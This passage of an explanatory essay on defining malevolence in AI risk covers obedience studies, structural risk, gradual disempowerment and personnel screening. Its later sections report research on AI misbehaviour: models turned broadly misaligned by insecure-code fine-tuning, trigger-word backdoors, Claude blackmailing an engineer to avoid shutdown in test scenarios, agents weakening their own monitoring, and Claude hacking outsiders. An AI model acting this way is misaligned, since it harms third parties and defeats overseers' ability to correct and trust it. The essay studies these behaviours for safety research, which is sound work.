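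Other evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. In interviews after the experiment, 11 of 46 volunteers said without prompting that they had continued because they were convinced of its importance, but the other three-quarters didn't mention it. *Shock Treatment* describes a study in which present-day observers read descriptions of Milgram's conditions and estimated how far they would identify with the experimenter. Their estimates closely matched how many people had obeyed. However, Milgram never measured identification, and guesses made decades later are weak evidence of how his volunteers felt.

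Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, ran a new test without shocks. They asked people to choose a negative word, such as "stupid" or "cruel", for each of 30 groups in photographs, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. Among 198 postgraduates, those who thought they were helping neuroscience completed about 23 pictures on average, compared with 18 for those who thought they were helping social science, which people tend to regard as less scientific. A second experiment also found a difference, but a third didn't. The researchers suggest that the pandemic may have raised the standing of social science by then, which is possible but is also a convenient explanation for a failed result. The task was also much milder than giving a stranger electric shocks.

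The other famous experiment, Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is much weaker evidence. Zimbardo randomly divided male students into guards and prisoners in a mock prison. He had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners. He concluded that brutality was a natural result of wearing a guard's uniform and having a guard's power.

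But Zimbardo had told the guards beforehand that they could create boredom, fear and a sense of powerlessness. Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) draws on the experiment's archives and interviews with participants to show that the guards received detailed instructions and knew what results the experimenters wanted. They didn't know that the experimenters were studying them as well as the prisoners. Even so, some guards weren't brutal. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of a uniform alone, though it may show how readily some people become cruel when someone in charge encourages it.

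Haslam and Reicher ran their own mock prison, the BBC Prison Study, but took no leadership role inside it. The participants didn't automatically act out their assigned roles. The prisoners came to see themselves as a group, successfully challenged the guards and set up a more equal system. Later, a committed group who disliked that system conspired to replace it with a harsher hierarchy than the original.

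Together, these studies show that people with no special wish to harm can still do harm, especially if they believe in the cause. They don't show that people are helpless in a bad system. In an AI company, staff who believe they are saving the world may be easier to lead into dangerous work than staff who are merely obedient.

### Injustice without a crime

Milgram's volunteers could hear the man they thought they were hurting, but in many harmful systems nobody is close enough to notice the harm. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave an example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Sandy, a single mother with two children and a poorly paid job, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats she can afford are far from work, so she needs a car, which leaves her less money for rent. She finds a flat but can't pay the deposit of three months' rent,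 so her family may become homeless.

Everyone Sandy deals with obeys the law, and some of them are kind to her. Landlords commonly ask for deposits, and developers have ordinary reasons to renovate buildings. Young calls the result a structural injustice. It arises when many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and their combined actions leave some people at risk of poverty or domination while others benefit. Testing people's character would not have helped Sandy, because a kinder landlord would still have had a mortgage to pay.

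### Accidents, misuse and structure in AI

In 2019 researchers usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes the conditions under which people make decisions and how those conditions affect technology.

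One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. According to one much-debated interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a huge war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it made hidden nuclear missiles easier to find. A government that feared losing its missiles might strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself and used no AI in the attack.

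A structural risk is one that would stay much the same even if a single person behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered it.

They also describe a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

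This is good evidence that commercial and career pressures can make people accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. It is less clear that one person acting differently would have made no difference. An engineer who insisted on keeping the brake might have saved a life, or might have lost the argument to a colleague more worried about the unit's future.

### Losing control without a takeover

The most ambitious structural argument about AI describes a catastrophe that needs neither a malevolent person nor a rebellious machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies through many small decisions to replace human work with AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

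1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour.
2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, including making decisions. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
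3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so people have less money to spend and businesses have less reason to produce what they want.
4. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and use AI in their offices, courts and police forces. They need their citizens less and have less reason to fear strikes or revolts.
5. Companies and governments use their growing power to change laws and public opinion in ways that speed up the replacement of people.
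6. People can no longer influence important decisions. In the worst case, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can't meet their basic needs.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology harmful to people might survive without human followers.

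Competition can cause such changes even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose companies that leave most decisions to AI start with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while more cautious rivals grow by 5%. After 17 years, the companies that rely on AI will have more than half the market, even though every cautious company has stayed cautious. Persuading individual executives to be more careful would slow this down only if enough of them agreed or a law bound them all.

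The usual remedies could also make matters worse. A government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from poverty, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues support this part of the argument with the example of states that live off oil, which need little tax from their citizens and can often ignore them. The comparison is reasonable but has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive such a change. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, and a state with an AI army might not.

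A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume, sometimes implicitly, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is questionable because people who were losing their jobs might vote for restrictions or bring the economy to a halt, and companies whose customers had no money might have to cut their spending on AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies will already be using their wealth to weaken such resistance. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will react while they still have enough power to succeed.

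*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors. It concludes that much of the prevention has to happen after developers have built the systems, in how society uses AI and meets people's needs. Security at the laboratory would do little to help, since this risk doesn't depend on anyone stealing the systems.

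But malevolent people could become more dangerous in such a future. A cruel ruler has always needed human guards and officials, some of whom may refuse his orders or join a coup. If AI systems replaced them to save money, the next tyrant would face much less resistance, even though nobody had intended to help him.

### How conditions select and shape people

The political system also affects who gains power, since ruthless people have an advantage in political chaos. A country that chose its leaders by lottery would have malevolent leaders only about as often as malevolent people occur in the population. Althaus and Baumann add that power tends to corrupt, so a ruler's cruelty may partly result from his position.

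Social conditions may make a whole population more callous. Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, compared social conditions with people's scores on D, the common tendency behind the dark traits. The scores came from questionnaires completed on the team's website by 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and 144,576 people in the 50 American states. For each country and state, the researchers combined figures on corruption, inequality, poverty and murder from about 20 years earlier into a single index. People in places with worse conditions tended to have higher D scores.

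Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, describes the effect as small, while *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*, a University of Copenhagen announcement, calls it moderate. With almost two million participants, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. There were also many exceptions. According to BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*, Zambia had bad conditions and very low D scores, while Singapore had fairly good conditions and high scores.

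The study doesn't show that bad conditions cause dark traits. Using older figures makes it less likely that the participants themselves had caused the conditions, but corruption often lasts for generations, and selfish people may have helped create it. The researchers didn't know how long participants had lived where they said they lived. The website's visitors aren't a random sample, and people in different cultures may use the same answer scale differently. Someone who prefers the middle of the scale will score higher on dark traits than someone who strongly rejects every selfish statement, even if the two behave alike.

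Other research is mixed. BBC Science Focus reports that a comparison of 49 countries by the psychologist Peter Jonason and others found higher narcissism in more corrupt countries, but not higher psychopathy or Machiavellianism. The economist Jonathan Schulz tested behaviour instead of self-descriptions. He and his colleagues had people roll a die in private, paid them for reporting certain numbers, and found more cheating in countries with more corruption. But when he compared the United States with Morocco, people in both countries were about equally willing to cooperate fairly. Moroccans cooperated less because they expected less fairness from others.

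This difference between distrust and callousness matters for a trait-based definition. A distrustful person may behave much better after moving to a place where people keep their promises, but a callous one may not. Since D includes beliefs that justify selfishness, both could score high on a questionnaire.

Genetic research doesn't rule out a social cause either. Althaus and Baumann cite estimates that genes account for roughly 30–50% of the differences in adult personality, while the environment that family members share accounts for only about 5–25%. But such studies mostly compare people within one society. If everyone in a country grew up with the same corruption, the corruption might make them all more selfish without explaining any of the differences among them.

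Zettler suggests that reforms against corruption and inequality might reduce dark traits in later generations. The evidence for this is thin, but such reforms are worth having for other reasons.

### When a leader dies

If only the system mattered, a country would do about as well after its leader's sudden death as before. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by comparing economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who had died in office from illness or accident since the Second World War. The timing of such deaths is largely a matter of chance, so a bad economy was unlikely to have brought the leader down.

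They found that growth changed more after these deaths than it normally would. The effect was strongest in autocracies, with no clear effect in democracies. They estimated that a one standard deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

In a 2009 study, Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since chance can decide whether an attempt succeeds. Countries were more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. One person's death can therefore affect a country's institutions as well as its economy.

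Neither study measured cruelty, and a kind but incompetent leader may ruin the economy. For autocrats, the results do disprove the claim that replacing people changes little. They also suggest that the claim is likely to be true where courts, parliaments and elections limit what any one leader can do. Someone whose orders a powerful AI obeyed without question would be in a position more like an autocrat's than a prime minister's.

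Althaus and Baumann give another reason to think that both systems and individuals matter. The murder rate depends on social conditions, but psychopathy is still a strong predictor of who commits murder. Nikita Khrushchev also did much less harm than Stalin, although they broadly shared an ideology.

### Who is answerable?

People responsible for a disaster may find a structural explanation convenient. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. He thought even "accident" assigns more blame, at least for products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter took the post to mean that much of the danger from AI comes from negligence, which is neither an accident nor misuse.

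Young answered this worry by distinguishing guilt for a past wrong from responsibility for changing an unjust system. Sandy's landlord isn't guilty of making her homeless, but he and everyone else who takes part in the housing market share a responsibility to work for better rules. People who have more power to change the system, or who benefit more from it, have more of this responsibility.

In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that this lets people off too lightly. If someone has a responsibility to act this year and does nothing, by next year they have done something wrong and others may blame them. Nussbaum's objection seems right, and it makes the structural account more useful. Even if an executive is not to blame for the race she joined, she can be to blame for lobbying against a law that would have slowed everyone down.

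Haslam and Reicher reach a similar conclusion about people who carry out cruel policies. If followers act because they believe in what they are doing, they aren't helpless, and it is fair to hold them accountable.

### Verdicts on the harmful organisation and the proud racer

The structural account fits the harmful organisation better than any definition of malevolence. Replacing any one employee would change little, because the next person would have the same targets. Calling the organisation malevolent would encourage people to look for a villain and leave the targets in place. Most of the responsibility lies with the directors, who set the targets and could change them. If they learn that the targets cause harm and keep them, they are in the same position as the indifferent executive.

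The proud racer is a mixed case, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 10 to each of them. Skipping the safety tests raises a developer's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, whatever her rival does, so it is worth 4 to her. It also creates a danger of catastrophe, which she counts as a loss of 3. An ordinary developer will therefore skip the tests even if pride plays no part in her decision, and so will her rival. Each then has the same chance of winning as if both had tested, but faces the danger from two untested systems, so both would prefer that neither had skipped the tests.

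If a regulator adds a fine of 2 for skipping the tests, the total cost of skipping rises to 5. An ordinary developer stands to gain only 4, so she runs the tests. The proud racer values winning at 15, which makes skipping worth 6 to her, so she skips the tests and pays the fine. Here her pride does cause the danger, and replacing her with an ordinary developer would remove it. Raising the fine to 4 would also remove it, because skipping would then cost her 7.

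## Whether an AI system can be malevolent

All six actors are people or organisations that build, steal or use AI. But AI systems also do harmful things that nobody asked for, so people may wonder whether a system can itself be malevolent.

Suppose a patient dies because an AI system advised a nurse to give him far too much of a drug. The system may have been obeying a murderer who told it to give this advice. It may have acquired a general tendency to give harmful advice during its training. Or the hospital may have set it the target of freeing beds, which the patient's death helped to meet. The nurse would see the same message in each case, but the remedies differ. If the system merely obeys its users, arresting the murderer is enough, since it would give an honest user good advice. An arrest would not remove a harmful tendency, or cruel values that a system had taken over from its owner.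 If the target led to the advice, the hospital needs a better one, though that may have loopholes too.

### From insecure code to hitmen

The best-known evidence that AI systems can acquire harmful tendencies in training comes from an experiment that researchers first released in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and adds new tests. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw.

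As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who complained about a husband, and in another answer it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a set of test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The same training produced a rate of about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

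They also trained models on other material to find out what caused it.

| Training examples | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, without comment | 20% misaligned |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Help with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model now helped with such requests |
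| Number sequences from a model under instructions to be "evil and misaligned" | Misaligned, most often when the question looked like the training examples |
| Number sequences from an ordinary model | Misaligned rarely or never |

The code for the class was identical to the code that caused the misalignment. Writing flawed code for a teacher who asks for it is helpful, but slipping it to an unsuspecting customer is sabotage. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's perceived intent in the training examples matters, and not just the code. The assistant in those examples has intent in the way a character in a story does, and it doesn't follow that the trained model intends anything.

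The experiment also shows that obeying harmful requests differs from having harmful tendencies. The models that had learned to help with harmful requests would have been useful to the sadist, but they didn't start behaving harmfully toward other users. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to innocent ones. A laboratory that tests only whether its model refuses to help criminals could miss this tendency.

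The misaligned answers were mostly statements rather than actions, and another AI model judged how harmful they were. Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### What "evil" means in a persona vector

While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. Anthropic's work on "persona vectors", which Chen and colleagues released in 2025, looks for a character trait in these numbers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, summarise the method as a comparison of two instructions:

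1. The researchers instruct the model to be evil and record its activations.
2. They instruct it to be kind and record them again.
3. They subtract the second set from the first, and the difference is the persona vector for "evil".

Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands, and they averaged (5, 2) under the evil instruction and (1, 2) under the kind one. The vector is the difference, (4, 0), so only the first activation is related to evil. Adding the vector to a model's activations as it runs makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less evil.

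According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along such a vector and how much of the trait appears in its answers. They proposed comparing training data with the vectors to flag suspicious data before anyone uses it.

The vector could be a useful warning sign, but it can't show which definition of malevolence applies. A model told to be evil may produce cruel wishes, callous remarks and dangerous advice. The vector combines whatever these have in common, so it mixes the wish to harm with the trait of not caring.

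Scoring the answers creates the same problem. Li and colleagues asked an AI judge to rate from 0 to 100 how "harmful, deceptive, evil, or misaligned" each answer was. This scale combines harmful effects with the bad will that "evil" suggests, so an answer that tells a kayaker he can do without a life jacket might score the same whether it reads like a careless mistake or a hope that he drowns. The judge's scores also correlated only at about 0.6 with human ratings of the same answers.

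### Villains in the training text

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn many characters from human writing, and that training on sabotage makes them act like the villains. Anthropic's *persona selection model* holds that AI assistants appear to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to work to instil this. If that is right, the people and characters a model can imitate presumably include bad ones.

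Several groups found support for this in 2026. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features linked to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers artificially strengthened single features in well-behaved models, misalignment rates reached up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

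*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an even more direct test. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations and shows that these directions existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout harmful fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misalignment, which rose to 45.4% as they were added more strongly.

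A model can learn to be bad in general even when its training task only requires bad code. In a 2026 paper that *Knowingly Wrong* summarises, Soligo and colleagues argue that this happens because the training process finds the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

Li and colleagues think that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They gave fine-tuned models 822 questions and measured how far each question was from the training examples, using the activations of the model before fine-tuning. Answers became less evil as the distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that they had only instructed to be evil did not consistently show this pattern.

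They also tested whether a "misalignment direction" found in one model could be used to correct another. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both models had acquired the same evil character, removing the insecure-code direction should also have lowered the rate.

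This seems to conflict with the finding of a common set of directions, though perhaps not completely. Li and colleagues found similar directions in models whose training examples all looked like ordinary advice or conversation. The villain may be real but appear mainly in settings that resemble the training examples. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning also damages a model's general grasp of characters, in which case some nasty answers might be closer to a malfunction than to a role.

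These results should worry the well-meaning leaker, because anyone who downloads his model can fine-tune it on a narrow task and might unintentionally make it broadly harmful.

### Whether "trait" fits

Human dark traits tend to occur together and to last for years. AI systems resemble people more in how these traits cluster than in how long they last.

A model that learns one kind of bad behaviour often shows others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad training data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, which one might expect if the subjects have a common core. But such a model only partly resembles a malevolent person. It may casually recommend a hitman yet still refuse an openly criminal request, and few people who would do the first would do the second.

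Unlike a person's sadism, the tendencies can also depend on tiny details in the text of a question. Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to the ends of eight questions without changing what the questions meant. The average evilness score for the same question varied by about 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the fragment.

Some harmful tendencies appear only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues found that some models behave badly only when a message contains a trigger, such as a particular word. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies, such as mixing in good data, made misalignment disappear from general tests, but it still appeared when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. A proud developer racing to release a model could run a quick general test, get a perfect result and release the model with the problem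 still there.

Good behaviour can be just as inconsistent. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's AI model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some training carries over widely, however. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional situations where an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

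The researchers then got the same result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, using quite different examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained this way also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on situations like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Claude also behaved worse when the story gave the AI a different name.

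The effects of training on an AI system aren't inherently narrow, since teaching the reasons for good behaviour seems to generalise more widely than teaching the behaviour. But an observer can't easily tell from the training examples whether a change is narrow or broad. In an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment training but ended up with different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

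Psychologists identify traits by lasting differences between people, such as those in D, even though each person's behavior varies with the situation. By that standard, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some support for describing AI models as having traits. The company found that models which often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Even so, the models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Test scores may therefore be a fair guide to which of two models is worse, even if they poorly predict how often either will misbehave.

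Psychology also distinguishes passing states from lasting traits, and according to *What is malevolence?*, a state of mind can be malevolent too. A model that turns vicious after a trigger word but is polite in its next conversation fits the description of a malevolent state better than a malevolent trait. For most purposes, the clearest report would name both the model and the setting. A hospital, for example, can act more easily on a report that a certain model gives dangerous advice when a medical question resembles its training data than on one that calls the model "evil".

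### Whether "intent" fits

The agent that blackmails an engineer has no ill will in the strict sense, because the engineer's distress is useful to it only as pressure. But it seems to choose harm as a means, as the zealot does, so the wider intent-based definition appears to cover it.

The insecure-code model sounds far more hateful, but the language of intent fits it less well. Betley and colleagues describe its harmful behaviour as "non-goal-directed". It recommends a hitman in one conversation and praises Nazis in another, without working towards anything.

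Researchers could test an AI's intent by changing what the harm would achieve, without deciding whether the AI has a mind. If the engineer cancels the shutdown, an agent that was using blackmail as a means should stop. If it continues when it has nothing to gain, or passes up a harmless way to reach the same goal, harm looks more like an end in itself. The same test would distinguish the two bombing generals if the enemy surrendered. Repeating the test in many settings would also show whether the aim lasts beyond a single conversation.

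Being able to predict behaviour in this way is the best reason to speak of an AI's intent. Investigators also find the idea hard to avoid. Lindsey notes that inquiries into unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which it said might be benign over-persistence. An agent that removes a monitor because it obstructs a task needs clearer limits, but one that removes it to avoid detection can't be trusted even when it seems to respect those limits.

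Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would, probably because it had learned from science fiction. On this view, the intent belongs to a character and not to the system. The distinction matters for correcting the behaviour, and the researchers reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about its intended character and stories about admirable AIs. But if the system can send emails, the engineer it blackmails still faces a real threat.

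Talk of an AI system's intent can also draw attention away from the people responsible for it. Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes Claude's character, says in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that she thinks of Claude's training as the source of its traits, much as one might trace a person's traits to childhood. Developers choose that training. If the indifferent executive's product injures customers, the executive would probably welcome the claim that the product had malevolent intentions of its own, because it would shift the blame to the product.

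Denying intent can be just as convenient. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter the company sent to Congress after Claude had hacked outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, the letter blamed a misconfiguration and said the incidents weren't "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked this back. A misconfiguration can explain how an agent got the opportunity to break into a system, but not why it did so.

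It seems reasonable to say that an agent aims at something when it adjusts its behaviour to reach it, and that it chose harm as a means if it would have acted differently had a harmless route been available. Neither claim implies hatred, consciousness or guilt. "Malevolent" suggests all three to most readers, so it is a poor word for such an agent even where the wider definition applies.

### California's imaginary human

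An effect-based definition avoids most of these difficulties, but it would classify a medical system that gives wrong doses out of ignorance as malevolent, along with one that gives wrong doses in order to free up beds.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, also avoids the question of whether an AI system can be malevolent. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which include certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. In one kind of incident, a model acting without meaningful human oversight does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Nobody has to decide whether the model meant to do it or, since the law's duties fall on the developer, whether a machine deserves punishment.

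The comparison still depends partly on intent, because these crimes have mental requirements. A person who takes a stranger's coat by mistake, for example, isn't a thief. To apply the comparison, an official has to imagine a person who did what the model did in the same circumstances, and ask what a court would conclude about that person's state of mind.

Intent is easy to infer from blackmail, since people don't send a threat and a demand by accident. It is much harder to infer from the overdose. A human adviser who recommended the same dose might be trying to kill the patient or might have misplaced a decimal point, and the nurse would see the same message either way.

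## Screening people or limiting power

One way to try to prevent abuse of a powerful AI system is to screen the people who will train it and give it orders. Another is to divide power among them so that no one person can do much damage. Screening requires a definition of malevolence that works for candidates who have done nothing wrong yet, while dividing power requires almost no definition but has other drawbacks.

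### What a fairly good test would do

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs that involve control over powerful AI, and 3% of them have highly malevolent traits. About the same share of visitors to the Dark Factor website give worrying answers overall. Suppose a personality test flags 80% of the malevolent applicants and 10% of the rest. These accuracy figures are invented and probably optimistic.

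| | Malevolent | Not malevolent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Passed | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only about one in five of the people the test flags is malevolent. The test wrongly flags a fairly small share of decent applicants, but there are so many decent applicants that the wrongly flagged ones outnumber the malevolent people it catches. A flag is therefore a very poor reason to call anyone malevolent.

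A pass is more informative, because the malevolent share falls from 3% to about 0.7% among those who pass. A board with many good candidates for one job could reasonably use such a test, as long as it treated a flag as a reason to investigate further. The burden would fall mainly on the 970 people who had done nothing to deserve suspicion.

Faking removes most of the test's benefit. If malevolent applicants can guess the right answers and the test catches only 30% of them, it flags 90 and misses 210. It still flags the same 970 others, so only about one in twelve of the people flagged is malevolent. Among those who pass, the malevolent share is 2.3%, only slightly lower than it would be without the test. The 210 malevolent people who pass can also cite their results as evidence of good character.

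More of the test's flags would be correct in a group with a larger share of malevolent people. If they made up 11% of applicants, as in the earlier example where callous people sought and won power more often than others, about half the flags would be correct. Giving a second test to the 1,210 people already flagged could also help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, 192 malevolent people and 97 others would still be flagged. But anyone who passed either test would be cleared, so the number of malevolent people missed would rise from 60 to 108.

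When the danger is rarer, screening wrongly flags many more people for each one it correctly identifies. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) repeats an example from an earlier study of the polygraph, or lie detector, in which ten spies work among 10,000 government employees. If examiners make the test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees fail it too. If they adjust it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass.

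Althaus and Baumann hope for tests that nobody can fake. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, though a charming person may have fooled them and a powerful one may bribe them. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at seeing someone in pain. But researchers would have to develop such a scan by studying known psychopaths, so it might work less well on a disciplined person who has never been caught. Althaus and Baumann compare the role of a good test to that of a security clearance, for which investigators interview a candidate's former spouses, friends and neighbours. Most people would reject such scrutiny for an ordinary job, but they might accept it for control of an AGI.

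### Who may handle a nuclear weapon

The American armed forces have screened people for dangerous work for decades. Under their Personnel Reliability Program, a commander must certify anyone whose duties give them access to nuclear weapons or to the systems that control them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual for the programme, lists what the commander should consider:

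- personal conduct, especially dishonesty and rule-breaking
- emotional, mental and personality disorders
- debts, or wealth that nobody can explain
- crime, sexual harassment and assault
- misuse of drugs or alcohol
- breaches of security and misuse of computer systems

For most of these, the manual also lists circumstances that count in the person's favour. Emotional instability after a divorce, for instance, needn't disqualify someone who has recovered. The final decision is an "overall common sense judgment". A few grounds disqualify a person automatically, including severe drug addiction, drug dealing, the loss of a security clearance and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks.

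Commanders keep monitoring people after certifying them, and those people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. A commander can suspend someone temporarily without starting the removal process. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), anyone a commander finds unreliable receives written reasons within 15 days, and another official reviews the decision.

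Little of this screening concerns malevolence. The programme removes an officer who drinks too much because he might make a terrible mistake, even if he is kind to everyone. A callous officer who is sober and solvent could stay for years if he followed the rules, although the manual does mention aggressive and antisocial behaviour. In practice, the programme applies an effect-based standard, which it calls "reliability", so a commander can remove someone without accusing him of wanting to hurt anybody.

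The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that the programme was removing about 5,000 people a year from nuclear-weapons jobs because of drugs, alcohol, psychological problems and other difficulties. That was about one in 20 of the roughly 100,000 people it then covered. Herbert Abrams, the scientist who cited the figures, worried about the people with similar problems who were still on duty. The Defense Department said it was satisfied with the programme.

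By the end of 2016 the programme covered only 10,603 people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Air Force had moved more than 36,000 of its security staff to a separate scheme. The manual requires the armed forces to report each year how many people they removed and why, but doesn't give the totals.

Removal figures can't show whether the programme prevented a disaster, because nobody knows what the people it removed would have done. Low figures are just as hard to interpret. Government Executive's *Federal Agencies Continue to Shed Security Clearance Holders* (2016) reported that the National Security Agency withdrew 2.3% of the clearances it reviewed, the highest share of any intelligence agency, while the State Department approved 99.9%. The State Department may have hired better people or checked them less strictly.

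Screening can also become an end in itself. In 1992 the Defense Department was already adding more specific criteria and more reports from colleagues to the programme, according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992). By 2014, official reviews had found that such programmes were too complex, and that frequent inspections had left units more concerned with passing the next one than with whether their people were reliable. An AI company that had to document every employee's character could easily develop the same problems.

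### The anthrax letters

In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax at an Army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The government then asked its biosecurity advisers whether every laboratory with dangerous germs needed a reliability programme like the nuclear one.

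The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against screening people for malevolent intent in its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*. It found little evidence that the usual assessments could identify someone who would misuse a pathogen. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but the board thought that using them to identify malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". It had similar doubts about credit checks, because a graduate student with large debts is usually not a threat.

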